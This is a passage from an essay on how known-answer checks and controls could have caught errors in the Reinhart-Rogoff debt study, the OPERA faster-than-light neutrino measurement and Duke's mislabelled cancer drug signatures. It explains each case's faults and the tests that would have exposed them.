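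Both sides agree that the formula error mattered little by itself. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, calls its effect minor, and Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*, concedes that there would have been nothing substantial to discuss if it had been the only problem. Popular accounts often treat it as much more important. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion*, for example, attributes the −0.1% to "a basic Excel error". This is partly right, because the formula error and the copying slip together turned slow growth into a contraction. Without them, the figure would have been +0.3%, which would still have looked like a sharp drop from 3%.

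The error also affected the less-discussed category of debt between 60% and 90% of GDP. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) lowers average postwar growth in that category from 2.8% to 2.5%, and raises the average for debt above 90% from −0.1% to 0.3%. The drop between the two categories therefore shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 2.2.

### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded

The critics posted their working paper on 15 April 2013. Reinhart and Rogoff first replied in a statement dated the next day, which Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* reprints in full. They argued that the new results resembled their own medians, but did not mention the formula. They admitted the fault in a second statement soon afterwards, writing "Full stop" (quoted from the *Financial Times* in *How not to Excel*, 2013) and calling the error "a significant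 lapse on our part". They rejected the criticisms of the excluded years and the weights, writing in *Reinhart Rogoff responding to our critics*, a technical appendix to a *New York Times* article, that they "adamantly deny the other accusations".

The critics also had to correct their own working paper. Retraction Watch quotes their correction to a table note, which had listed the countries the formula left out as Australia, Austria, Canada and Denmark. The note omitted Belgium, the only one whose absence affected the −0.1% figure, and nothing in the list of four showed that a fifth was missing.

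### Filling the rows with known numbers

A known-answer check for this formula takes a few minutes. The analyst copies the summary sheet, keeps the formulas and replaces the country figures with numbers whose average is easy to work out.

| Numbers in the 20 rows | Correct formula | Formula that stops at row 44 | Fault exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in every row | 3 | 3 | No |
| 1 to 20, in order | 10.5 | 8 | Yes |
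| The squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to 400 | 143.5 | 82.7 | Yes |

The constant is a tempting choice, because everyone knows the average of twenty threes. But the average of fifteen threes is the same. The size of the error in an average that loses *k* of its *n* numbers is

faulty average − correct average = (*k*/*n*) × (average of the numbers kept − average of the numbers lost)

If every test value is the same, the kept and omitted values have the same average, so the error is zero. If the test values are 1 to 20, the formula keeps 1 to 15, which average 8, and omits 16 to 20, which average 18, so the error is 5/20 × (8 − 18) = −2.5. In the real data for the highest debt category, the formula omitted one value of eight. The kept values averaged −0.07 and the omitted value was 2.6, so the error was 1/8 × (−0.07 − 2.6), or about −0.3. Real countries resemble each other, so omitting a few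 changes the average little. The analyst can choose test values that differ much more, which makes the check far more sensitive than looking at the real result.

The series from 1 to 20 also fails to catch some errors. If a formula misses one row at each end, it averages 2 to 19 and still returns the correct answer, 10.5. Using the squares of these numbers would reveal the error, because leaving out the first and last rows lowers their average from 143.5 to 137.2.

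The test meets the four conditions. It was available in 2010, it uses the actual formula, the fault shifts the output by far more than any sensible tolerance, and the expected answer comes from arithmetic. It also doesn't require hindsight, because an analyst could run it routinely on every summary formula without suspecting any particular range. The fault affected all four columns, so a test on any one of them would have exposed it.

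The known-answer check would not have caught the copying slip, because the test numbers are entered after the step where someone copied New Zealand's average from the country's own sheet to the summary. To find the slip, an analyst would have had to compare each cell in the summary with the sheet it came from. *Reinhart Rogoff ten years later replication* reconstructs the correct average as about −7.64.

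### Why a row count is harder than it looks

Counting the rows that the formula spans is simpler than inventing data. The range from row 30 to row 44 has 15 rows, but the sheet lists 20 countries. Blank cells don't affect this count.

Checking how many numbers the formula averages is harder. In the highest debt category, the faulty formula averaged seven. The correct count was eight with Reinhart and Rogoff's choice of years, or ten with all the years included. An analyst who expected 20 would see the check fail even with a correct formula, because half of the countries never had debt that high. To find the correct count, the analyst has to go back to the country sheets and count those that contain a year with debt above 90% of GDP. Counting the filled cells that the formula already covers would give seven again, so the check would miss the error.

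Counting years instead of countries would have made the error more obvious. Herndon and colleagues report that Reinhart and Rogoff counted 96 years of debt above 90%, but only 71 of them contributed to the average. Belgium accounts for all 25 missing years, more than any other country had in that category.

Some cells also looked blank but were not. When Reinhart and Rogoff went through the file cell by cell for their *Errata*, they found a few "blank, but non-zero" entries that could disrupt formulas and changed some of the published results by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Counting such cells by eye can give a different total from the software's count. The 1-to-20 test misses this problem because it overwrites every cell. A separate test could put 2 and 4 in two rows and leave the other 18 empty. The correct average is 3, but a formula that treats blanks as zeros returns 0.3.

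### Years and weights

None of these tests can settle whether Reinhart and Rogoff should have weighted each country or each year equally. The United Kingdom has 19 years at an average of 2.4%, and New Zealand has one year at −7.6%. The average for just these two is −2.6% if each country counts equally and +1.9% if each year does, and both calculations are correct. A known-answer check can show which rule a spreadsheet follows, which is useful when a paper doesn't state it, as Herndon and colleagues say was the case here.

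Rogoff defends equal country weights as normal in international finance, because they limit the influence of one country's peculiarities and because successive years in the same country are not independent evidence. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year, but see no argument for giving both the same weight. The critics have the better case. Equal weighting is supposed to limit the influence of one country's peculiarities, but here it let a single New Zealand year, which included a long dock strike, lower the average for the whole category by about a point.

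The economist Angus Deaton, whose own work Ash had earlier criticised over a coding error, thought the attack unfair. In *On weights and coding errors* (2013), as Pollin quotes it, he warns that anyone who tries a range of weights will "eventually find something that changes". That is a good objection to a critic who reports only the alternative that overturns a result, but it has less force against the table of combinations above, which shows how the result changes with each choice.

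The excluded years are harder to classify. Reinhart and Rogoff left out 1946 to 1950 for Australia and Canada and 1946 to 1949 for New Zealand, but kept 1946 to 1949 for the United States, where output fell in three of the four years. They said they had only just obtained the early data for the three countries and had not yet cleaned it. The Daily Beast's *Rogoff and Reinhart Respond* called this convincing because Reinhart and Rogoff had since published results that used the data. If their explanation is true, they excluded the years because of a judgment about data quality, and a test with made-up numbers cannot show whether that judgment was right.

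But the *Errata* describes restoring two of those years, New Zealand's 1948 and 1949, as a "coding correction", because the authors' summary table had listed them as included. On that account, omitting two of the 14 disputed years was a mistake. An omission is a mistake if the calculation didn't do what its authors meant it to do, and only a written statement of what they meant can settle that. Comparing the years listed in the summary table with those in the formula would have exposed the discrepancy before publication.

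Restoring the two years raises average growth at debt above 90% of GDP from 0.3% to 1.0%. When Reinhart and Rogoff then took New Zealand's growth from the country's *Historical Statistics* instead, the average rose to 2.0%. The two sources place the same boom and slump a year apart, and the *Errata* says it is not obvious which is right. Rogoff later said the original series probably contained a transcription error. The choice of source for one small country changed the average three times as much as the formula error had.

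The choice of data series also affects the claim that Reinhart and Rogoff preferred to defend, that *median* growth is about one point lower when debt is above 90% of GDP. The corrected median falls by a full point between the two highest debt categories with the original series, as they had said, but by only 0.4 points with the *Historical Statistics*. Critics quote the 0.4-point figure against them.

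### Why outsiders needed the working spreadsheet

Herndon began with a term paper that required him to reproduce a published result. He expected to succeed and then argue about what caused what, but he kept failing to reproduce it. Pollin assumed that the student was wrong and, by his account to Reuters (reprinted by the World Economic Forum), pushed him for about a month before accepting that the problem was real.

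There was also a dispute over whether the data had been public. Rogoff points out that he and Reinhart posted their historical data in 2010, although the conference issue did not require it and only a handful of its several dozen papers did the same. Herndon and colleagues agree that the country data were online with full documentation of sources. However, the exact series, years and methods behind the published averages were missing.

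The table of combinations shows why this mattered. An outsider who weighted every year in the posted data equally would have got about 2.2%. Guessing the country weights would have lowered that to 1.9%, and guessing the excluded years as well would have lowered it to 0.3%. Reaching −0.1% would also have required guessing that the formula missed five rows and that someone had mistyped New Zealand's figure. Until then, the outsider would naturally have concluded that the data or the method differed in some way the paper didn't mention.

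Herndon asked for the full documentation three times. On 4 April 2013 Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet, with permission to publish whatever he found, and the critics posted their paper 11 days later. The fault was visible in the spreadsheet. The New Statesman describes a picture of it in which a blue box around the averaged cells ends before the bottom of the column. Two weeks after sending the file, Reinhart asked the critics not to share or post it, and they complied.

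Readers could have checked the overall average without the spreadsheet by averaging the growth rates in the published paper's table of individual countries, which covered the same longer period. Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that this table was free of the error. The published overall average, 1.7% growth when debt was above 90% of GDP, came from the formula that left out countries. The corrected average in the *Errata* is 1.9%, and rounding alone can't produce a gap of 0.2 points.

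## The loose cable behind the faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 a physics collaboration called OPERA reported that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass that rarely interact with matter, had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had passed through the Earth from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector in central Italy, and they seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The main cause of the error was an optical fibre that was not plugged in properly.

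OPERA checked its work far more carefully than Chang's group or Reinhart and Rogoff had. The physicists analysed the data blind, tested their method on simulated data, brought in two national metrology institutes to check the clocks, and repeated the measurement with a different kind of beam. Every check passed, because each one either bypassed the loose connection or was affected by the same error.

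### How to time a neutrino

Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, set out the method. At CERN an accelerator fires pulses of protons at a graphite target. The collisions produce short-lived particles that decay into neutrinos, and these pass through 730 km of rock to the Gran Sasso laboratory, which lies under a mountain. Light would need about 2.44 million nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) for the trip. The team wanted to know

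δt = flight time at the speed of light − measured flight time

so a positive δt means that the neutrinos arrived early. An early arrival of 60 ns is one part in 40,000 of the flight time, and light covers only 18 metres in that time. Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 cm, which is worth less than 1 ns, so most of the difficulty lay in the timing.

Each proton pulse lasted 10,500 ns, and any proton in it could have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected. The team therefore recorded the shape of every pulse and added up the shapes of the pulses that had led to a detection. They then shifted the pattern of neutrino arrival times until it best matched this total. With about 15,000 neutrinos, this method determines δt to within about 8 ns.

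The result also depends on the clocks at the two ends agreeing, and on the delay in every cable and device between a clock and the particles. These were the main links:

| Link in the chain | Delay | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Proton monitor at CERN to its recorder | 580 ± 5 ns | Comparison with two faster monitors |
| GPS clocks at CERN and Gran Sasso | 2.3 ± 0.9 ns apart | Swiss institute METAS in 2008, German institute PTB in 2011 |
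| 8.3 km fibre from the surface to OPERA's master clock | 40,996 ± 1 ns | Two-way signals in 2006, portable atomic clock in 2007 |
| Master clock to the detector's electronics | 4,263 ± 1 ns | Two-way signals and portable atomic clock |
| Light in the detector to a time stamp | 59.6 ns on average | Laser pulses and simulation |

The bad plug was at the underground end of the 8.3 km fibre, which carried a pulse every millisecond to set the master clock. The team assumed that each pulse took 40,996 ns to arrive, but with the plug badly seated it took about 41,069 ns. The underground clock was therefore 73 ns behind, so neutrinos that struck the detector got time stamps 73 ns too early, which made them look too fast.

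### From 60 nanoseconds to 6.5

The paper went through several versions:

| Version | δt | Statistical uncertainty | Systematic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint, September 2011 | 60.7 ns | ±6.9 | ±7.4 |
| Revised preprint, November 2011 | 57.8 ns | ±7.8 | +8.3, −5.9 |
| Final version, 2012 | 6.5 ns | ±7.4 | +8.3, −8.0 |

OPERA submitted the November version to the *Journal of High Energy Physics* but found the faults before the journal published it. There was nothing to retract, because the journal published only the final version, which appeared in October 2012 and gives a speed consistent with that of light.

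The uncertainties are almost the same with and without the faults. In the first preprint, the team allowed 1.0 ns for the underground fibres, when one of them was off by 73 ns. Such an allowance describes how precisely someone once measured a delay, so it can't cover a change that nobody knows about. The error bar therefore couldn't reveal the faults, although Adam and colleagues had used it to calculate that the anomaly was six standard deviations from zero.

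The quality of the fit could not reveal the timing error either, because moving every arrival time by the same amount changes the best value of δt but not how well the two shapes match. A common measure of mismatch, in which a value near 1 indicates a good fit, was 1.1 and 1.0 for the two proton pulses in each accelerator cycle, in both the November preprint and the final version.

### A plug and an oscillator

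*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (Giacomelli, 2013) gives an insider's account of how OPERA found the faults. After the year's data taking ended, the team re-measured the fibre on 6 to 8 December 2011 and found the bad connection. Giacomelli attributes the delay to the connection's sensitivity to capacitance, which slows the build-up of an electrical pulse. The clock pulses still arrived every millisecond, so nothing visibly failed.

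The bad plug caused an error of 73.2 ns, which was larger than the November result of 57.8 ns. Subtracting the error gives −15.4 ns, which would make the neutrinos slower than light, as if they were heavy. The physicists who had made the measurement checked the calculation at a meeting one Friday that December and got the same answer. In the confused discussion that followed, a young colleague said, "let us hope that there is not a second error".

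A few days later a group from Strasbourg found a second fault by feeding test signals from the detector into the data-acquisition system. The recorded time depended on when in the system's 0.6-second cycle the signal arrived. The oscillator in the master clock was running fast by 0.124 parts per million, so the time stamps gained 124 ns per second until the next cycle began. The error grew from zero at the start of a cycle to 0.6 × 124 = 74 ns at the end. Late stamps make neutrinos look slow, so the oscillator had offset part of the plug's effect. The physicist Strassler describes the same partial cancellation on his blog, *Of Particular Significance*. If nothing else in the analysis changed, the oscillator must have offset about 22 ns, because 57.8 − 73.2 + 21.9 = 6.5.

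Early news reports, such as Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result*, missed this. That article relays a claim that tightening the plug changed the delay by 60 ns, which would have explained the whole anomaly. If the re-measurement had given 60 ns, the physicists might well have stopped looking, with the oscillator still running fast. Even the −15.4 ns discrepancy they did get was only about one and a half times the combined uncertainty. A less suspicious group could have accepted it as agreement with the speed of light, but OPERA, to its credit, kept looking.

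### Why the earlier checks passed

METAS had calibrated the GPS receivers and atomic clocks at both laboratories in 2008, and PTB took a portable device to CERN and Gran Sasso in 2011 to verify the link. Both institutes did this correctly, and the surface clocks agreed to about 2 ns. But the calibration ended at the surface, and the bad plug was underground, at the far end of the fibre. Someone who reads that two national institutes verified the timing can easily assume that they verified all of it.

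The team had also calibrated the fibre, using two methods. In the two-way method, a signal travels down fibres A and B together, and the difference between its arrival times gives *t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>. Another signal goes down A and back up B, which gives *t*<sub>A</sub> + *t*<sub>B</sub>. Half the sum of the two results is the delay in A. A portable atomic clock gave the same value. Both measurements were correct when the team made them in 2006 and 2007, and their agreement was good evidence about the fibre in those years. But the plug's effect began in 2008, so the agreement was not evidence about the fibre from 2009 to 2011, when OPERA collected its neutrinos.

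OPERA also ran a positive control on its analysis. The team generated 100 simulated data sets, shifted all the arrival times by a known amount, and recovered the shift to within 0.3 ns. This showed that the fitting procedure was sound, but the control did not meet the same-path condition because the team added the shifts after the hardware stage, as in LIGO's software injections.

For the blind analysis, the team deliberately used outdated calibrations from 2006, which gave a δt of more than 1,000 ns. Nobody could tell how close the final answer would be to zero, or steer the analysis towards it, because the team added the proper corrections only at the end. This guards well against wishful thinking, but the calculation used the fibre's old delay both before and after the unblinding.

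Other checks compared one part of the data with another. Arrival times differed by 17.1 ± 15.5 ns between day and night, by 11.3 ± 14.5 ns between summer and the rest of the year, and by 14.0 ± 26.2 ns between low-energy and high-energy neutrinos. A constant error of 73 ns cancels out of all these differences. The results for 2009, 2010 and 2011 also agreed, but the plug was bad in all three years.

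The most persuasive check repeated the measurement with a different beam. From 22 October to 6 November 2011, CERN sent protons in bunches only 3 ns long, 524 ns apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its bunch without fitting shapes. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual and yielded only 20 usable neutrinos. Their values of δt scattered by 16.5 ns, so the average had an uncertainty of 16.5/√20 = 3.7 ns, making it about twice as precise as the main result from 15,000 neutrinos.

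In the November preprint, Adam and colleagues reported that this test confirmed the early arrival. It ruled out one plausible explanation, a mistake in the statistical treatment of the long pulses. But as Giacomelli points out, the 20 neutrinos got their time stamps from the same fibre and the same oscillator. Repeating a measurement with the same faulty equipment reproduces the error, and a smaller statistical uncertainty makes the wrong result more convincing. After the team corrected for both faults, the same neutrinos gave −1.9 ± 3.7 ns.

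### Muons that crossed both detectors

Independent evidence about OPERA's clock came from the Large Volume Detector (LVD), which is designed to detect neutrinos from collapsing stars and stands about 160 metres from OPERA in the same underground laboratory. Both detectors also record muons, charged particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Most muons come from above, but the mountain has a thin stretch towards the town of Teramo, and a few energetic muons come through it almost horizontally, crossing OPERA first and then LVD.

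Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 such muons in about 1,200 days of joint running between 2007 and 2012. For each they subtracted OPERA's time stamp from LVD's. The known answer is that a muon needs the same time to cover the same 160 metres every year, so the average difference should not change. It did:

| Period | Muons | Average time difference |
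|---|---|---|
| August to December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 ns |
| January to April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 ns |
| May to August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 ns |
| September to December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 ns |
| June to November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 ns |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 ns |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 ns |
| January to March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 ns |

The average was 595 ± 8 ns in the periods up to August 2008 and after the repair, and 668 ± 4 ns in between. OPERA's time stamps had been 73 ± 9 ns too early for more than three years. The comparison alone doesn't show whether OPERA's clock or LVD's had shifted, but LVD's three sections each have their own clock, and the three clocks agreed throughout. The shift also disappeared when OPERA's team fixed the plug.

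The close match with the directly measured 73.2 ns depends partly on how the muons from May to August 2008 are classified. Their average lies about halfway between the two levels, which suggests that the plug came loose during those months, but Agafonova and colleagues counted all 23 as coming from before the fault. Without them, the average for the good periods falls to 577 ns and the shift grows to about 91 ns, roughly two standard errors above the directly measured value. The jump and its timing are not in doubt, but its size is less certain than the published figure suggests.

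The muon data also showed the oscillator fault. Muons arrive at random moments in the 0.6-second cycle, so the team could plot the time difference against the position in the cycle. The time stamps drifted by 114 ± 14 ns per second, which agrees with the 124 ns per second that OPERA had measured directly.

Since the muons never went near CERN, the comparison doesn't depend on the distance to Geneva. The subtitle of *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) presents this independence as the chief merit. The comparison doesn't cover the GPS link between the laboratories or the proton timing, but it does cover the underground equipment that the institutes' calibration had left out.

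### Could OPERA have done this before the announcement?

Most of the data already existed by the end of 2010, nine months before the first preprint. By then the two detectors had recorded 55 shared muons up to August 2008 and 135 after that.

A short calculation gives the number needed. The time difference for a single muon scatters by about σ = 50 ns, so the averages of two groups of *n* muons differ by chance by about σ√(2/*n*). To see a shift Δ at *k* standard errors, the team needs

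*n* = 2(*k*σ/Δ)²

muons in each group. With Δ = 73 ns and a strict threshold of *k* = 5, this comes to 24. Shared muons arrive at a rate of 0.27 a day, or nearly 100 a year, so three months of joint running on each side of the fault would have been enough. The actual records bear this out. The muons from the last four months of 2008 already differed from those of 2007 by 92 ± 15 ns. Anyone who had made the comparison at the end of 2008 would have seen that a clock had moved, before OPERA collected any of the neutrinos in its preprint. Not knowing about the oscillator would have made little difference, since its drift adds only slightly to the scatter.

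Giacomelli recalls that the physicists had to wait several months for the muon result because only about two muons arrive each week. They needed muons from after the repair to see whether the difference returned to its old value, but the 2008 jump was already in the archived data.

The teams could also have thought of this check without knowing about the plug or suspecting any other part, as a yearly test that two neighbouring clocks still agreed. LVD had known about the thin stretch of mountain since 1997, and the two collaborations originally planned to look for shared events to study very large cosmic-ray showers. They only had to exchange a list of muon times. But nobody seems to have thought of using these muons to test the clocks until OPERA had a result to explain.

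The test also depended partly on luck, because it compares OPERA with its own past. If the plug had been bad from the first day, the time difference between the detectors would have been 668 ns throughout, with no jump. To find the error, the physicists would then have needed to know the true flight time, about 540 ns for the measured path of 162 metres, and the delays inside both detectors. LVD's delays were not fully known even in 2012.

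A similar comparison of the clocks, using neutrinos, would have missed a shift of 73 ns. The two detectors had also recorded 147 pairs of neutrinos from the same proton pulses, but the two neutrinos in a pair can come from anywhere in a pulse of 10,500 ns. The differences between their recorded times therefore scatter by about 4,300 ns, and the average of 147 of them is uncertain by about 350 ns.

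Measuring the fibre again would have been simpler than any of this. Giacomelli writes that OPERA could not do it before the 2011 data taking ended. That may explain the delay between September and December, but not why four years had passed since the last measurement. The OPERA records in the muon study have a gap from 5 December 2008 to 1 June 2009 and another at the end of 2009. If the experiment was idle then, the team could have repeated the measurement in either gap, early enough to save most of the data.

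### Going public, and the later measurements

OPERA said it reported the anomaly because no systematic uncertainty it knew of could explain the effect. Many physicists saw the result as a failed known-answer check. Standard theory predicts that the speed of neutrinos at this energy differs from the speed of light by less than one part in 10<sup>19</sup>, so the early arrival pointed to a fault in the equipment. Giacomelli calls the result embarrassing and says that physicists immediately suggested checks, including new measurements of all the cables. But OPERA could not simply adopt the expected answer, because the experiment was meant to test it.

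Earlier measurements did little to confirm or rule out OPERA's result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 matched the speed of light to two parts in a billion, about 12,000 times closer than OPERA's result, but their energies were more than a thousand times lower. MINOS, an American experiment with a similar baseline, found an excess over the speed of light of 5.1 ± 2.9 parts in 100,000, which was compatible with both OPERA's 2.4 and no excess.

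In November 2011 another group at Gran Sasso argued that neutrinos moving faster than light would have given off a telltale radiation, which nobody had detected. The argument depends on theory about how such particles would behave, although Live Science presents it as proof that the result was wrong. Physicists were still examining how firm the argument's limits were when OPERA announced the faults, according to a note added to *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012). Like the biochemical evidence against Chang's structures, the argument gave good reason for doubt but could not locate the error.

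The same note reports a more direct test. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had caught seven neutrinos from the short-bunch beam of October and November 2011, and their speed was compatible with that of light. OPERA had timed 20 neutrinos from the same beam, and they had seemed to confirm its anomaly. The seven ICARUS neutrinos were better evidence because a separate detector timed them.

OPERA and LVD reported the faults and the muon comparison to their supervising committees in March 2012. In May CERN provided two more weeks of short-bunch beam, which OPERA used with an improved timing system. Its follow-up paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), gives a δt of 0.6 ± 0.4 ns, with a systematic uncertainty of 3.0 ns. For three antineutrinos from the same run, δt was 1.7 ± 1.4 ns. Borexino, LVD and ICARUS, three other detectors at Gran Sasso, also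 timed neutrinos from the new beam, and Giacomelli reports that they obtained similar results.

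## Swapped and shifted labels in cancer genomics, a clinical trial and political psychology

OPERA's faults changed its measurements, but in the next three cases the main errors were in how the measurements were labeled. Researchers at Duke University listed the wrong genes and confused the cancer cells that a drug kills with the ones that survive it. A team at Johns Hopkins University mistook its treated patients for its untreated ones. A group studying personality and politics reported the traits of liberals as those of conservatives.

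### Why accuracy misses a consistent swap

Suppose a program has to predict, from the activity of one gene, whether a drug will work on a patient's tumour. It first learns a rule from a set of labelled tumours. The *sensitive* ones, which respond to the drug, have readings above 5, and the *resistant* ones, which don't, have lower readings. The program then makes predictions for ten new patients. The last two columns show what happens if someone exchanges the two labels everywhere, both in the tumours used for training and in the patients' records:

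| Patient | Reading | True response | Prediction | Swapped record | Swapped prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Sensitive | Sensitive | Resistant | Resistant |
| 2 | 9 | Sensitive | Sensitive | Resistant | Resistant |
| 3 | 8 | Sensitive | Sensitive | Resistant | Resistant |
| 4 | 7 | Sensitive | Sensitive | Resistant | Resistant |
| 5 | 6 | Sensitive | Sensitive | Resistant | Resistant |
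| 6 | 4 | Sensitive | Resistant | Resistant | Sensitive |
| 7 | 3 | Resistant | Resistant | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 8 | 2 | Resistant | Resistant | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 9 | 2 | Resistant | Resistant | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 10 | 1 | Resistant | Resistant | Sensitive | Sensitive |

The accuracy is nine out of ten in both versions. With the labels swapped, the program learns that high readings mean resistance, so every prediction flips along with the record it is checked against. But a doctor who follows the predictions from the correct labels gives the drug to patients 1 to 5, who all benefit, while one who follows the predictions from the swapped labels gives it to patients 6 to 10, of whom only patient 6 benefits.

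Mislabeling the gene doesn't affect accuracy either, because the program uses only the readings. If the heading names gene 97 when the readings came from gene 98, every prediction stays the same, but the claim about which gene matters is wrong.

If only the training labels are backwards, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. An analyst who sees 10% may rightly suspect a reversed label but reverse the patients' records instead of the training labels. Accuracy then returns to 90%, but both sets of labels are wrong, much as a second inversion hid the first in Chang's protein maps.

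Counting the patients in each class can help detect a swap. Six of the ten patients are sensitive, but the swapped records list only four as sensitive. If there were five in each class, the counts would be the same with or without the swap.

### The Duke signatures

In late 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a method for matching cancer patients to chemotherapy drugs. They started from the NCI60, a panel of human cancer cell lines with public data on how each line responds to every chemotherapy drug in use. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They used these genes, the drug's *signature*, to predict how patients would respond. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work, and clinical trials were using the signatures to assign treatment.

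Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, examined the method because colleagues there wanted to use it. The published descriptions gave too little detail to follow, so in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009) they worked backwards from the posted data, figures and gene lists.

The signature for the drug cisplatin contained the shifted rows. Plotting the activity of the published genes did not separate the sensitive and resistant cell lines at all. Moving every gene down by one row, so that row 98 of the data table replaced row 97, produced a clear split. Duke's own software then reproduced the published figure exactly, and 41 of the 45 entries in the gene list matched after the shift. The software had picked genes that did distinguish the cell lines, but the published list named the genes one row above them.

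The four remaining entries are harder to explain. They covered three genes involved in DNA repair, including ERCC1 and ERCC4, which the Duke group had singled out as a biological reason to trust the signature. The software had not selected any of the four entries, and two of them weren't on the chip that measured the gene activity. A reader who checked whether the listed genes made biological sense would therefore have been reassured by entries that did not come from the analysis.

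For a second drug, pemetrexed, all 85 genes matched after the shift, but the sensitive and resistant labels were backwards. A lung cancer trial was using the signatures to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin, so if the method worked at all, the reversal could put patients on the wrong drug.

Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug whose labels they could compare across sources. They partly blame the use of 0 and 1 instead of names. The software's output shows which two groups of cell lines it compared, but not which group is sensitive.

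The reversals were also inconsistent. For paclitaxel and doxorubicin, the 2006 paper's figures had the cell-line labels reversed, while a 2008 paper from the same group had them correct. Both papers nevertheless reported better-than-even predictions for patients. As the toy table shows, reversing only the training labels should turn good predictions into bad ones. Either the patients' labels also switched between the two papers, or the predictions did not come from the cell lines as published.

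### Counts, duplicates and a drug that could not work

The first public warning was a mismatch in class counts. The Duke group reported doxorubicin predictions for 122 leukaemia patients, 23 sensitive and 99 resistant, but the data sets they cited contained 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones. Coombes, Jing Wang and Baggerly pointed this out in 2007, about a year after the original paper. Potti and Nevins replied that the labels were accurate and that their approach was "reproducible and robust".

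A swap alone would have given 28 and 94, so something else was wrong too. In the file Duke posted, the 122 columns of patient data held only 84 distinct samples, and some samples were labeled sensitive in one column and resistant in another. A replacement file in 2008 listed 95 samples, 80 of them distinct. According to the study that had collected them, 48 of the 80 were sensitive, 10 intermediate and 22 resistant. The replacement file labeled 13 as sensitive, 61 as resistant and 6 as both. It mislabeled at least 29 sensitive samples as resistant, but no resistant samples as sensitive.

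Another of the group's papers provides an accidental negative control. It reported very good predictions of which breast cancer patients would respond to treatment that included cyclophosphamide. This drug has no direct effect on cells in a dish, because the body first has to convert it to its active form. The cell lines therefore showed no differences in their response to it, so their data could not be used to derive a cyclophosphamide signature.

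The usual measure of such predictions is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen responder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-responder. Guessing gives 0.5. The published AUC was 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they reconstructed the predictions as best they could. Reversing one set of labels turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*, which would raise their figure only to 0.652, so a reversal can't account for the published result. When they applied the whole method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

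Nevins had defended the method by citing this breast cancer study as a blinded validation. Co-authors later said that the study was never blinded, according to *Duke Scandal Timeline*, a chronology of the affair. The timeline also records that in May 2008 Holly Dressman, a co-author of the group's main papers, privately warned Nevins by email that she could not verify the signature for another drug, topotecan. Duke suspended enrolment in its three trials in autumn 2009, two years after the first published criticism. In June 2010 the National Cancer Institute was still asking for data and code that would justify the trials, according to the timeline.

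### A cell line named after its resistance

The data already contained a positive control for the reversed labels. One cell line is named NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. In Duke's doxorubicin file, it was in the sensitive group.

Looking up this one line meets the four conditions. Its name and drug data were public. It was in the training data and went through the same files as the other lines. A complete label swap always moves it to the wrong group, and its correct label comes from tests outside Duke. An analyst could routinely run the same check for every drug by looking up the most resistant line in the public data.

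Duke's file marked its columns as sensitive or resistant but had no names on its columns or rows, so Baggerly and Coombes could identify the cell lines only by matching the file's 8,958 rows of numbers against the public data.

Testing a known cell line would not reveal errors in the patients' labels or shifted gene names. To check the patients' labels, the analyst needs a patient whose response is on record at the hospital that treated them. To catch shifted gene names, the analyst could add an invented gene to the table, with a high reading in every sensitive line and a low one in every resistant line. The program should select this gene and report it under its invented name. If the names were shifted, the program would report a neighbouring gene's name instead.

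### What the misconduct finding changes

In November 2015 the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that oversees publicly funded health research, found that Potti had committed research misconduct at Duke. According to the US health department's notice, *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), he altered data sets to make predictors look more accurate. He reversed the responder status of 24 of the 133 subjects in a manuscript on adriamycin, and switched the recurrence status of 46 of the 89 samples in a file meant to validate a different predictor. He also stated in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded.

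Potti, who had resigned in 2010, neither admitted nor denied the findings. Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015) counts more than ten retractions. Duke settled lawsuits by trial patients in May 2015, according to The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015).

The notice does not mention the shifted gene names or establish whether each error that Baggerly and Coombes found was deliberate. In 2009 they described the common errors as simple ones that are easy to make with spreadsheets and numeric labels. Such a mistake could easily shift a row by one, but it is a poor explanation for reversed labels in 24 of the 133 patients, because a coding slip would normally reverse all 133.

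Selective relabelling also affects accuracy differently from a complete swap. Changing only patient 6's record in the toy table from sensitive to resistant raises accuracy, the usual measure of quality, from 90% to 100%.

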